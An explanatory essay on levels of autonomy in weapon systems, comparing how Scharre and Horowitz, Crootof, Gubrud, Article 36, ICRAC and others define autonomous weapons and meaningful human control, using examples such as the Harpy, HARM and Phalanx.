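# Levels of autonomy in weapon systems and the debate over meaningful human control

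## Who selects the target, and why human control became a question

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, chooses and attacks ("selects and engages") targets that no person has specifically chosen. The weapon system includes the launcher, sensors, targeting process and communications links as well as the munition. Since 2012, governments, lawyers, soldiers and campaigners have argued publicly over how much of the choice of target a machine may take over, and what people must still do for an attack to count as theirs. Much of the argument concerns "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013 for the human involvement that any use of force should have, but its meaning is still disputed.

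### The tasks in one attack

An attack is a series of tasks, and armed forces gave several of them to machines long ago. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Radar detects and tracks the aircraft, and a computer works out what it probably is and passes the result to the pilot. The pilot has no image of the aircraft, only the radar data, its altitude and airspeed, signals from a radio system that identifies friendly aircraft, and a general understanding of the situation. The pilot uses this information to select a specific aircraft or group of aircraft as the target.

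The pilot also decides when to fire, though a computer sets the moment for some weapons that need very exact timing. After launch the missile guides itself, and the pilot cannot call it back. Some missiles lock on to the target before they leave the aircraft. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on a sensor called a seeker, and home in on whatever fits their settings. Militaries have also automated the timing of the last task, detonation.

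Machines therefore do, or help with, nearly everything except selecting the target, and even the selection relies on data from machines. The choice remains the pilot's because of how the pilot fires the missile. A missile that locks on after launch carries no data about the particular aircraft the pilot has in mind, so the pilot has to make sure that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. Human choice here depends on tactics and training as much as on the hardware. The same missile would raise different questions if someone fired it into a wide stretch of sky to find its own target.

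This division of labour goes back to the Second World War. The German Wren torpedo, one of the first homing weapons, ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship and fired at it, using the homing to correct their aim rather than to search for targets. Scharre and Horowitz argue that this sort of automation has given people more control over force, because a guided bomb can hit one building, or one floor of it, where earlier air forces bombed whole cities. That is a good argument about guidance, but the dispute is about how targets are selected.

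A weapon with a human in the loop, such as the pilot's missile, attacks only targets a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the machine selects targets and a person can stop it; with a human out of the loop, the machine selects them and nobody can stop it. Machines that select targets are not new. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive systems, which shoot down incoming rockets and missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armed forces still typically use autonomous weapon systems only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising who can intervene. The ICRC makes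 an exception for mines, which it counts as crude autonomous weapons and which armies have used with far less restraint. It also reports that militaries are now using autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more situations.

### The rules of war and the people they bind

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to every attack whatever the weapon. Three of its principles matter most here.

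The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A truck is therefore a lawful target when it is carrying soldiers to the front, but not when carrying a family away from it.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a commander may not destroy an apartment block full of civilians to kill one sentry on its roof.

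Precautions in attack are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. For example, a unit with a drone overhead should check through the drone's camera before it shells a house where it believes fighters are sleeping.

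All three require judgement about a particular situation, and small differences can be decisive. In an ICRC example, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others only as a wish to talk. A combatant who is a lawful target may be wounded and protected a few seconds later.

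Duties under the law of war fall on people. Additional Protocol I places some of them expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC adds a more general reason, that states and armed groups are abstract entities and can follow the law only through what human beings decide and do. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons also puts the duty to follow the law of war on the persons who authorise, direct or operate the weapon (2023 text, in Danzin, *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*). The ICRC wants a new treaty containing prohibitions, while the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), does not support a ban. Their agreement that people bear the legal duties suggests that the main difficulty lies elsewhere.

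Someone who fires at a chosen target can judge it at roughly the moment of the attack, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon system has to judge in advance, without knowing what will trigger a strike or exactly where and when it will happen. In the ICRC's view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area it covers and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC concludes that such weapons should attack only objects whose legal status is unlikely to change after activation, such as tanks, radars and warships, and that using them against people is difficult if not impossible to reconcile with the principle of distinction.

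*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) objects directly to arguments of this kind on the ground that distinction, at its core, regulates how people use weapons and not the weapons themselves. This seems right for most weapons, but customary law does prohibit any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC thinks that some systems whose workings change through machine learning after activation would fall under that prohibition. For other systems, the ICRC also reasons largely about use, including what the weapon is used against, where, and for how long. The two sides therefore disagree partly about a factual question, which is how well a commander can foresee what the weapon will strike.

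### Three worries

If the law already binds whoever launches the weapon, it is not obvious what a requirement of human control would add. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reviews statements by supporters of such a requirement and identifies three concerns: that nobody would answer for a machine's errors, that people would hand over a moral responsibility, and that the weapon might escape control.

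An accountability gap is a case in which a machine causes unlawful harm and no court or commander can hold any person responsible. Suppose a weapon that complies with the law when it works properly malfunctions and destroys a bus. People designed it, tested it and sent it out, but none of them chose the bus as a target. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) examines who could be held responsible. Punishing the machine is pointless, since it cannot suffer. The doctrine that makes superiors answer for their troops' crimes is hard to apply, because an officer may be unable to foresee what the weapon will do and has no way to punish it. Programmers and manufacturers would probably escape liability too, unless they had meant to commit a crime, and in the United States defence contractors generally have immunity for the design of weapons. The ICRC's principle that people remain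 accountable does not solve this problem, because even if a rule puts the duty on a commander, a court may still find that the commander neither intended the result nor could have known of it.

The worry about moral responsibility would remain even if courts could always find someone to prosecute. Weighing likely civilian deaths against military gain is a moral judgement, and some writers hold that people ought to make it even if a machine could reach a lawful answer. Human Rights Watch argues on grounds of human dignity that a machine should not determine who dies, because it cannot comprehend the value of a life or what its loss means. Defenders of the weapons reply that a robot would not shoot out of fear or anger. It would not hold back out of compassion either, and Human Rights Watch warns that an autocrat could use such weapons on a crowd of his own people, which soldiers sometimes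 refuse to fire on. Better sensors or software would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should decide.

Loss of control is the most technical of the worries. Militaries generally do not want weapons they cannot control, as Horowitz and Scharre concede, but some will take greater risks than others, especially if they think a rival is ahead. Failures could also occur on a new scale, because a faulty autonomous weapon system could keep selecting and attacking the wrong targets, whereas a rifle that goes off by accident fires one shot. War makes such faults more likely. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, none of which would arise to the same degree in peacetime. Good testing directly addresses the worry about control and may also narrow the accountability gap by showing what a commander could have foreseen.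 It does not address the objection that people should make the decision to kill however reliable the weapon is.

### How the argument became public

These concerns reached a wide public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It issued the call with a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*, published jointly with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Two days later the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive.

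The United Nations took up the subject the following spring. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, had written a report for the Human Rights Council. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) defined the weapons as systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention", which is nearly the same as the Pentagon's definition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London on 23 April 2013, with nine non-governmental organisations on its steering committee, according to its *Consensus*. On 30 May Heyns presented his report in Geneva and asked for a "global pause" in development and deployment, according to a UN press release that Lawfare reprinted. This was the first time that states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to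 Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. In November 2013, a year after the campaigners' report, the 117 states then party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts the next May.

### Control or certification

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote their two papers in early 2015, between the first and second of those meetings. Horowitz was then an associate professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania. The web page for *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists his later post as director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, which receives the requests for senior approval of autonomous weapon systems. Scharre, a policy analyst, then directed a programme on future warfare at the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published both papers.

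Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former US Navy F/A-18 pilot, was an engineering professor working on robotics at Duke University when she published her reply. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019) recalls a version of the attack that Scharre and Horowitz describe. Her job was to bring a radar-guided missile close to an enemy aircraft, give it an initial estimate of the target's position, fire, and fly to safety once the missile's radar had locked on.

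Horowitz and Scharre think that a pilot in such an attack, with only seconds to decide and only machine data to go on, still has meaningful control, because the pilot makes an informed judgement about whether the attack is lawful and appropriate. Cummings, by contrast, thinks that people in that position are prone to error, since stress and lack of time lead them to overlook information they need, and she calls meaningful human control "illusory". Under her alternative, meaningful human certification, people would approve the target and the conditions of the attack beforehand, and rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances.

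The two positions overlap. Horowitz and Scharre also want weapons tested and operators trained, and Cummings also wants a person to approve the target. She wrote in 2019 that computer vision was still far too unreliable to pick out moving targets in battle, and that people had to keep that task for the time being. They disagree mainly about the time between approval and impact, when the soldiers may get out of the truck and a family may get in. The question is whether a person must control each attack, or whether it is enough to approve the target and certify the weapon beforehand. The case for real-time control depends on people's record of catching errors before the weapon strikes, while the case for certification depends on whether tests can predict what a weapon will do against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

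## The Harpy loitering munition and Horowitz and Scharre's categories of autonomy

States had begun to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva without agreeing on what they were. Scharre and Horowitz addressed that question in their introduction to autonomy in weapons, published on 13 February 2015. They mostly left law and ethics aside and sought to establish what autonomy is, how weapons already use it, and what would make a weapon autonomous. They started from the premise that autonomous weapons, however defined, generally did not exist yet, so a definition that included large numbers of weapons already in service was almost certainly wrong. Much of the later dispute over their categories stems from this premise.

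### Ten levels or three dimensions

Engineers have often described automation as a scale of levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 a person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 the computer does everything and need not tell anyone.

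Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, mentions another scale, with eleven levels, that the US Air Force's research laboratory used to grade how independently a machine observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Crootof thought such gradations useful to engineers but too fine for a treaty. One weapon might observe very independently but act with little independence, while another does the reverse, and it is not obvious which should be the greater legal concern.

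Scharre and Horowitz argued that people who talk about levels of autonomy rarely mean the same levels. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned the idea of levels altogether. Scharre and Horowitz traced the confusion to the word "autonomy," which refers to at least three separate things. They called these dimensions and held that a machine's place on one does not determine its place on the others.

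One dimension of autonomy is the relationship between the machine and the person in command. Some machines do a task for a while, then wait for a person to tell them to continue. Others carry on alone while someone watches and can step in, and a third kind runs without anyone able to step in. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder measures roughly this dimension only.

Another dimension of autonomy is the machine's complexity, which people describe as "automatic", "automated" or "autonomous", roughly in increasing order. A mechanical thermostat is automatic and a programmable one is automated. Some people would reserve "autonomous" for a device that learns, such as the Nest thermostat. All three will heat an empty house unsupervised, so a machine can become more complex without much change in its relationship to its owner.

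The remaining dimension is the task the machine performs. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch and, once set, operate with no human in the loop, so they would rank equally high on a scale like Sheridan and Verplank's. But the toaster's task is to brown bread, while the mine's is to kill people. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. For example, a self-driving car may steer itself to the airport after a passenger has chosen the destination.

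Of the three, complexity is the most tempting basis for defining autonomy, because a weapon that learns and reasons seems more alarming than one that runs on a few fixed rules. In 2011, British Ministry of Defence doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems with a human level of understanding of their situation and called everything below that automated. Crootof objected that, under this definition, a weapon could find and attack its own targets and still count as automated, so Britain's stated policy against autonomous weapons would restrict almost nothing.

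In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, a pair of articles from 2014, Scharre added that people tend to raise the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. People thought chess needed intelligence until a computer won at it, then said the computer was only calculating. An armed force that waits for its machines to become truly "intelligent" before it calls them autonomous may hand over the choice of targets without noticing. Nor does a weapon have to be clever to be dangerous, as the Patriot air defence system showed in 2003 when it shot down friendly aircraft. Scharre did concede that operators find it harder to predict what a complex machine will do. Complexity is therefore a good guide to how much testing a weapon needs, but not to who chose the target.

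### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre and Horowitz define the three loop positions only for the function of selecting and engaging specific targets.

With a human in the loop, the weapon may use automation to find, track, aim at and home in on a target, as long as a person has chosen that individual target or specific group. With a human on the loop, controllers can see which targets the weapon has selected and can halt it. They may be too slow to prevent a first mistaken shot, but they can stop later ones. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks any targets it finds in a general class, such as tanks or radars, across a broad area, and nobody can monitor it or call it off.

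Under this usage, a missile that no one can recall or even watch after launch still has a human in the loop, because a person chose its target beforehand. An interview in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* still classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous and notes that no one supervises them once they are in the air. The phrase "in the loop" suggests continuing contact, which the definition does not require. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues that the image of a loop was useful for simple systems but no longer is, because systems have become more complex, although it still gives people some comfort that a human is accountable.

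Scharre and Horowitz define the categories formally without using the image of a loop. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to select and engage targets" that no person has specifically decided to engage. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operators can monitor its performance and halt it if necessary. A semi-autonomous weapon automates one or more targeting functions but, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that a person has decided on. "Autonomous" therefore covers both on-the-loop (supervised) and out-of-the-loop weapons.

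Horowitz and Scharre use "decided" only for people because they did not want to argue about whether a machine can decide anything. They use "specific" to distinguish choosing a particular radar from choosing radars in general. They also suggested plainer names, "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons, which express their meaning more exactly but never caught on.

A weapon can therefore become more autonomous in the everyday sense without changing class. If engineers enabled a missile to dodge defences, change its route and recognise the exact tank its crew had chosen, it would remain semi-autonomous, because the crew would still be choosing the target.

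### Two weapons that destroy radars

The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that attacks air defence radars. It looks like a small drone but does not return, and Scharre and Horowitz class it as a kind of cruise missile. Its crew launch it towards an area rather than at a specific target, and it flies a search pattern there. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it compares the radar signals it detects with a library of known hostile ones. When it finds a match, it dives into the radar without human confirmation. The crew know what type of target the Harpy will hit, but not which one, where or when. Israel has sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

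The American HARM, or high-speed anti-radiation missile, also finds radars by their emissions and destroys them, but Scharre and Horowitz class it as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous. They justify the distinction by comparing flight times. The Harpy has a maximum range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes, roughly 1/36 of the Harpy's flight time.

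Suppose a commander suspects that a radar is in a valley 80 kilometres away, but nobody has located it and it is not transmitting. A HARM fired at the valley would spend nearly all of its four and a half minutes of flight getting there. Unless a radar in front of its seeker was transmitting when it arrived, it would run out of fuel and hit the ground. A Harpy would take about 26 minutes to reach the valley, but could then circle for more than two hours until somebody turned a radar on. The Harpy is designed to be launched before anyone has found a radar, while a HARM is only worth firing afterwards.

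A weapon's level of autonomy does not depend on the quality of its seeker. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than those of a homing missile. A better seeker would make the HARM more likely to hit the intended radar, but its crew would still have chosen that target. The Harpy would be just as autonomous with a worse seeker, though more dangerous.

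The time and area that matter are those in which the weapon can search for something to attack, not its total time in the air. Some cruise missiles also fly for hours, but towards a fixed point that a person has chosen. Their crews may have no recent picture of that point at impact, and have to rely on the nature of the target and a general estimate of who is likely to be near it. That is a real weakness in human control, but a different one from the Harpy's, because these missiles do not search for targets.

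Scharre and Horowitz do not specify how many minutes or square kilometres separate homing from searching. They did not need a threshold to distinguish weapons that differ by a ratio of 36 to one, but the differences between other weapons are smaller.

They also found that weapons like the Harpy were surprisingly rare. In early 2015 it was the only operational weapon of its kind they could identify, although the technology was decades old. The United States had developed two others, Tacit Rainbow against radars and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System against tanks, but deployed neither. Scharre thought that armed forces had practical reasons not to field such weapons. In his view, a weapon in contact with a person is less likely to hit friendly troops or civilians, or to miss everything and waste an expensive munition. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a person in the loop for choosing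 the target. Both are called loitering munitions, a term that covers weapons that choose their own targets and weapons whose targets are chosen by a person.

The preference for a human link weakens when an enemy can jam the link. A commander then has to choose between sending the weapon only against fixed targets people have already picked and letting it find its own targets. Scharre wrote in 2014 that nations would inevitably face this choice.

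### Torpedoes, submunitions and mines

The wartime Wren torpedo belongs in the same category as the HARM. In principle it could have homed in on any ship's propeller, but it had little chance of meeting a ship other than the one its crew had fired it at. Scharre and Horowitz compare its use to that of a rock or an arrow, with a sensor added to correct the aim. They also put a fighter pilot's missile that locks on after launch in this category, because the pilot's tactics confine it to the intended aircraft.

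The sensor-fuzed weapon is harder to classify. It is a bomb that releases smaller munitions over a group of tanks, each with its own seeker, and no one assigns a particular munition to a particular tank. Scharre and Horowitz nevertheless call it semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the group and the munitions fly too briefly to search several square kilometres for another group. In a later report on the use of such weapons, their own think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), instead described each submunition as one that "selects and engages a specific target in the group without human intervention". The two accounts describe the same behaviour but differ on whether choosing among ten tanks counts as selection once a person has decided to attack all ten.

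Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous probably depends on how narrowly a person has defined the group of targets. Ten tanks in a column on a road are a specific group in any ordinary sense. "The armoured vehicles in this province" is also a group, but an order to attack it would leave nearly all the choice of targets to the machine. Scharre and Horowitz do not define how specific a group must be, so the strictness of their semi-autonomous category depends on how one reads "specific".

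An encapsulated torpedo mine lies in the sea until a passing ship activates it, then opens and releases a torpedo that homes in on a nearby target. In 2015, Russia and China both had one in service, the PMK-2, and the United States had retired its own. Scharre and Horowitz put the weapon in the same category as the Harpy because the people who lay the mine choose its location but not the ship it attacks, although the torpedo itself may work much like one that a submarine crew fires at a ship in view.

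Ordinary mines are harder to classify under the scheme. Nobody decides which person or vehicle will set one off, and nobody can intervene when it happens, so on a plain reading every mine is an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz exclude mines, arguing that they are simple and therefore predictable, and that they stay where people put them. The second reason fits the rest of their argument, since a mine has no area to search. The first fits less well because it classifies mines by their complexity, which Scharre and Horowitz had just argued is a separate matter from who selects the target.

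Crootof also excludes ordinary mines, but does so in her definition. She defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts on conclusions it draws from information it has gathered, whereas a traditional landmine merely reacts to a trigger. A mine that used the pressure on its sensor to work out whether a child or a tank was above it would count as autonomous. She admits that one could fairly call this distinction arbitrary. According to Sari, the states' group of experts in Geneva has generally left mines out as well, because it considers them adequately covered by an existing protocol to the CCW.

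### Whether homing weapons already select their targets

The most persistent objection to Scharre and Horowitz's scheme is that a homing missile also selects its target. Mark Gubrud made the broadest version of this objection just before states met again in Geneva in April 2015 (Gubrud 2015). He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign against autonomous weapons, and had argued with Scharre and Horowitz before their paper came out.

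Gubrud argues that after launch, an anti-ship missile has only signals from an antenna and a lens to identify the ship that the captain chose. These signals change with the angle of view and the weather, and an enemy may distort them. The missile's computers score the signals against a stored description, and the missile attacks if the score is high enough. Engineers can set the threshold high, but if they required complete certainty, the missile would never hit anything. There is therefore always some chance that it will mistake a cruise liner for a warship. In his view, the machine is making a lethal decision, whatever a person intended at the start.

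He therefore proposed a much simpler test, which he called "autonomy without mystery". A system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. Striking its intended target does not make it semi-autonomous, but means only that "it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". By this test the Wren, the HARM and the pilot's missile are all autonomous weapons.

Crootof made a narrower objection. She accepted that a missile which locks on before launch attacks a target selected by a person. She was less sure about missiles that lock on after launch. People limit what these missiles may attack, but she did not think that was enough, because people will limit every autonomous weapon in this way. No commander will simply order a machine to "eliminate the enemy". Her test was whether a person had picked a particular target or only described a type. She cited the British Brimstone missile, whose radar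 seeker compares whatever lies in its path with a stored signature, rejects what does not match and keeps searching. She could not tell from public information whether its operators gave it one specific target or a set of characteristics, and she would have called it autonomous only in the second case. Her test is close to Scharre and Horowitz's, and she thought their definitions made the need for a specific target clearer than the Pentagon's had.

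Scharre and Horowitz replied in a footnote that if having a seeker amounted to selecting a target, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". They saw a significant difference between a munition that homes in on a target a person has chosen and one that searches a wide area for its own targets, and they had reworded their definition to make this difference clear.

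The remark about fuss is the weaker half of the reply. A practice may be old and still deserve the name, and Gubrud answered that the fuss was about the future, not the past. The remark also assumes that a broad definition would condemn everything it covered, but a definition does not settle the policy. Gubrud would have banned weapons that hunt for targets, with exceptions in the treaty for existing types that states could accept, such as automated defences against incoming munitions. Crootof, whose definition was also fairly broad, concluded almost the opposite, that a complete ban was unlikely to succeed because autonomous weapons were already in lawful use.

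The other half of the reply is much stronger. When a submarine crew fires a Wren, they can first check that the ship in front of them is an enemy warship, so the legal duty to verify targets applies to a specific object. A Harpy's crew have no specific object to verify. They can only judge the area, the hours and the library of signals, and hope that no one has put a matching radar somewhere it would be unlawful to attack. Gubrud is right that both weapons can mistake one thing for another, but calling both autonomous hides the fact that a person has examined the target only in the Wren's case.

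Gubrud's best example is a weapon that fits neither description neatly. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon then entering production, could steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, identify its assigned target among nearby ships and plan its final approach, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. It is also semi-autonomous under Scharre and Horowitz's definition if an officer has chosen the specific ship it is to attack. By the time the missile arrives, however, software must match a description of that ship against several moving ships, some of which may not have been there at launch. The more a weapon has to search for its chosen target, and the more other things it might find, the less the officer's choice determines what it hits. On this scale, the missile falls somewhere in the wide gap between the Wren and the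 Harpy, where Gubrud expected the semi-autonomous category to be stretched to cover more weapons.

### The weapon or the way people use it

Scharre and Horowitz repeatedly say that an assessment has to consider the whole weapon system and its intended use, not only the seeker. This matters a great deal for other weapons but little for the HARM, because its four and a half minutes of flight leave only one sensible way to use it.

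A missile's class can depend on what its crew knows when they fire it, as with the American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. The US Navy had this missile in the 1980s for attacking Soviet ships beyond the horizon, and retired it in the 1990s. According to Scharre, naval officers said that nobody had ever properly understood how to use it. The missile could search for a ship, but the Navy had no good way of finding out where the Soviet ships were, and so no good idea of where to send it. With that information, Scharre remarks, it would have been a homing missile, though the hardware would have been identical.

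Crootof thought that a definition should not work like this. Hers turns on what a weapon "is capable of", and she explained it with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. In one mode the owner points it at a dirty patch and it cleans there. In another it works out the size of the room and decides for itself where to go. An owner who only ever uses the first mode still has an autonomous vacuum cleaner. In the same way she counted South Korea's SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot for the border with the North, as an autonomous weapon even though it reportedly fired only after consulting human supervisors, because it also had a mode in which it could fire without them. (Scharre and Horowitz found that sources disagreed about whether it had such a mode.)

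Crootof made a related criticism of Horowitz and Scharre's category of human-supervised weapons. The definition requires that operators be able to watch and intervene, but not that they do so. A weapon therefore stays in the category even if its crew walk away from the console. She argued that supervision should be governed by rules about use and should not affect how a weapon is classified.

Classifying weapons by capability, as Crootof does, has a practical advantage, because an inspector can examine a missile's range, seeker and software but not the intentions of whoever will fire it. If a weapon's class depended on its use, a state could stockpile weapons that hunt for their own targets and declare that it would fire them only at targets its officers had chosen. But capability is too broad a test. A pilot could fire almost any missile that locks on after launch into an empty stretch of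 sky and let it home in on whatever came into view. The missile is capable of this, even though it would usually be wasted. Taken literally, Crootof's test would then cover many of the weapons that she was willing to call semi-autonomous.

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, draws the same line as Scharre and Horowitz between the HARM and the Harpy, but holds that users can move a weapon across it. A homing missile begins to move into the Harpy's category if they widen the conditions for its release so that its seeker may acquire any member of a class within a search area. The draft that states were discussing in Geneva in June 2026, which Sari quotes, combines a test of capability with a test of use. Its main clause covers any system that "can" identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It then excludes a system when the people planning or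 carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The definition would therefore exclude an anti-ship missile fired at a frigate that the launching crew had located, but include the same missile if it were sent to search a strait for any warship it could find.

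## Definitions of meaningful human control, from Article 36 to Horowitz and Scharre

Knowing who selects the target does not settle how much that person must know or do for the attack to be under meaningful human control. Campaigners, policy analysts and scholars have proposed several answers since 2013, and three example attacks show most of the differences between their definitions. In the first, a fighter pilot fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. In the second, a warship's Phalanx gun, which the crew have switched on, shoots down an incoming missile. In the third, a Harpy circles over an area until a radar there starts transmitting, then attacks it. Few people in the debate object to the first two attacks, but many object to the third.

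### The definitions of Article 36 and the robot arms control committee

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to British policy. In March 2013 a junior defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in its 2011 doctrine the defence ministry had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and thought this would be legal if the system applied the law of war properly. A promise of human control alone excluded very little because, as Article 36 observed in *Killer Robots* (2013), somebody would always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission. Article 36 argued that this was clearly not enough.

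Article 36 proposed three requirements for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the attack. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need someone to consider the target, the context and the likely effects at the time.

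The pilot meets these requirements. The Phalanx crew act when they switch the gun on, not at each shot, so they meet the requirements only if defending the ship against a group of missiles counts as one attack. The Harpy's crew also take a positive action by launching it, but they probably fail the information requirement, because nobody has found a particular radar yet or can give them a reason for attacking it. A crew might still argue that a library of hostile signals and a map of an empty desert are "adequate" information.

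The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the scholars' group to which Gubrud belonged, set a much stricter standard at the first Geneva meeting. ICRAC (2014) listed three minimum conditions:

- Whoever commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and has to be in a position to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the planning.
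- People must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm.
- There must be a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

The pilot fails this test because they have only seconds to decide, only a radar picture to go on and no way to call the missile back. The Harpy's crew fail it too, so the standard does not distinguish a missile that homes in on a chosen aircraft from a weapon that searches for radars. The Phalanx crew can shut their gun down but have no time to deliberate about each incoming missile. ICRAC nevertheless said such systems may be acceptable for defence against military objects. It pointed out that they repeat a small set of actions from a fixed base, under constant watch, in uncluttered surroundings where the risk to civilians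 is very low. These reasons are sensible, but most of them concern the weapon's setting, which the three conditions do not mention.

### Horowitz and Scharre's survey of current practice

Horowitz and Scharre began with a case that everyone would reject as meaningful human control. A person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires every shot, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. A soldier who kills an enemy with a sword is at the other extreme. Most modern attacks fall in between, and Horowitz and Scharre surveyed them to find out what distinguishes them from the button case.

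Their ground combat example is a squad entering a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the raid, and each soldier may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. All of them make significant decisions, and it is hard to say which of these decisions human control refers to.

Responsibility for attacks from the air also shifts between people. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders did so beforehand. If a new threat appears during the flight, the pilot may have to decide alone and very quickly. When aircraft support troops, a controller on the ground may have the main responsibility. In each case, sensors and computers help to find the target and guide the weapon to it. Naval commanders depend on computers in much the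 same way when they fire at ships beyond the horizon. The crews of defensive systems such as Phalanx control the system by setting its rules of engagement, deciding when to switch it on, and watching so that they can switch it off, but they do not approve individual shots.

From this survey Horowitz and Scharre derived three essential components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
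2. Operators have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. The design and testing of the weapon, and the training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

The requirement of an informed decision excludes a person who presses a button without enough information to decide. The necessary information can be divided among several people. A pilot may rely on the planners who chose the target, and the planners are then responsible for that choice. A missile that nobody can recall may still be under control if design, testing and training ensure that its operators understand what it will do in a given environment and where its limits are. Horowitz and Scharre thought Article 36's "adequate" information a more realistic standard than ICRAC's "full" awareness.

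The pilot and the Phalanx crew meet the definition, as expected, since it was drawn from what they do. The Harpy's crew could meet it too. They consciously decide to launch, and they can judge whether the attack is lawful if they have good reason to believe that every matching radar in the area belongs to the enemy's air defences and that no civilians are nearby. They would probably not meet the definition if they used the Harpy over a town. The three components therefore restrict how people use autonomous weapons but do not rule them out as a class.

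CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre's think tank, presented the components in Geneva in April 2015 as an account of how people control weapons that are not autonomous. Its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) left open whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control.

### Whether existing practice sets the right standard

Horowitz and Scharre's main argument against ICRAC's definition is that people have used weapons without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and have never been able to call back a thrown rock. A definition that soldiers have rarely met would outlaw weapons that nobody objects to, including some that make civilian casualties less likely. It would also not identify what is new about autonomy.

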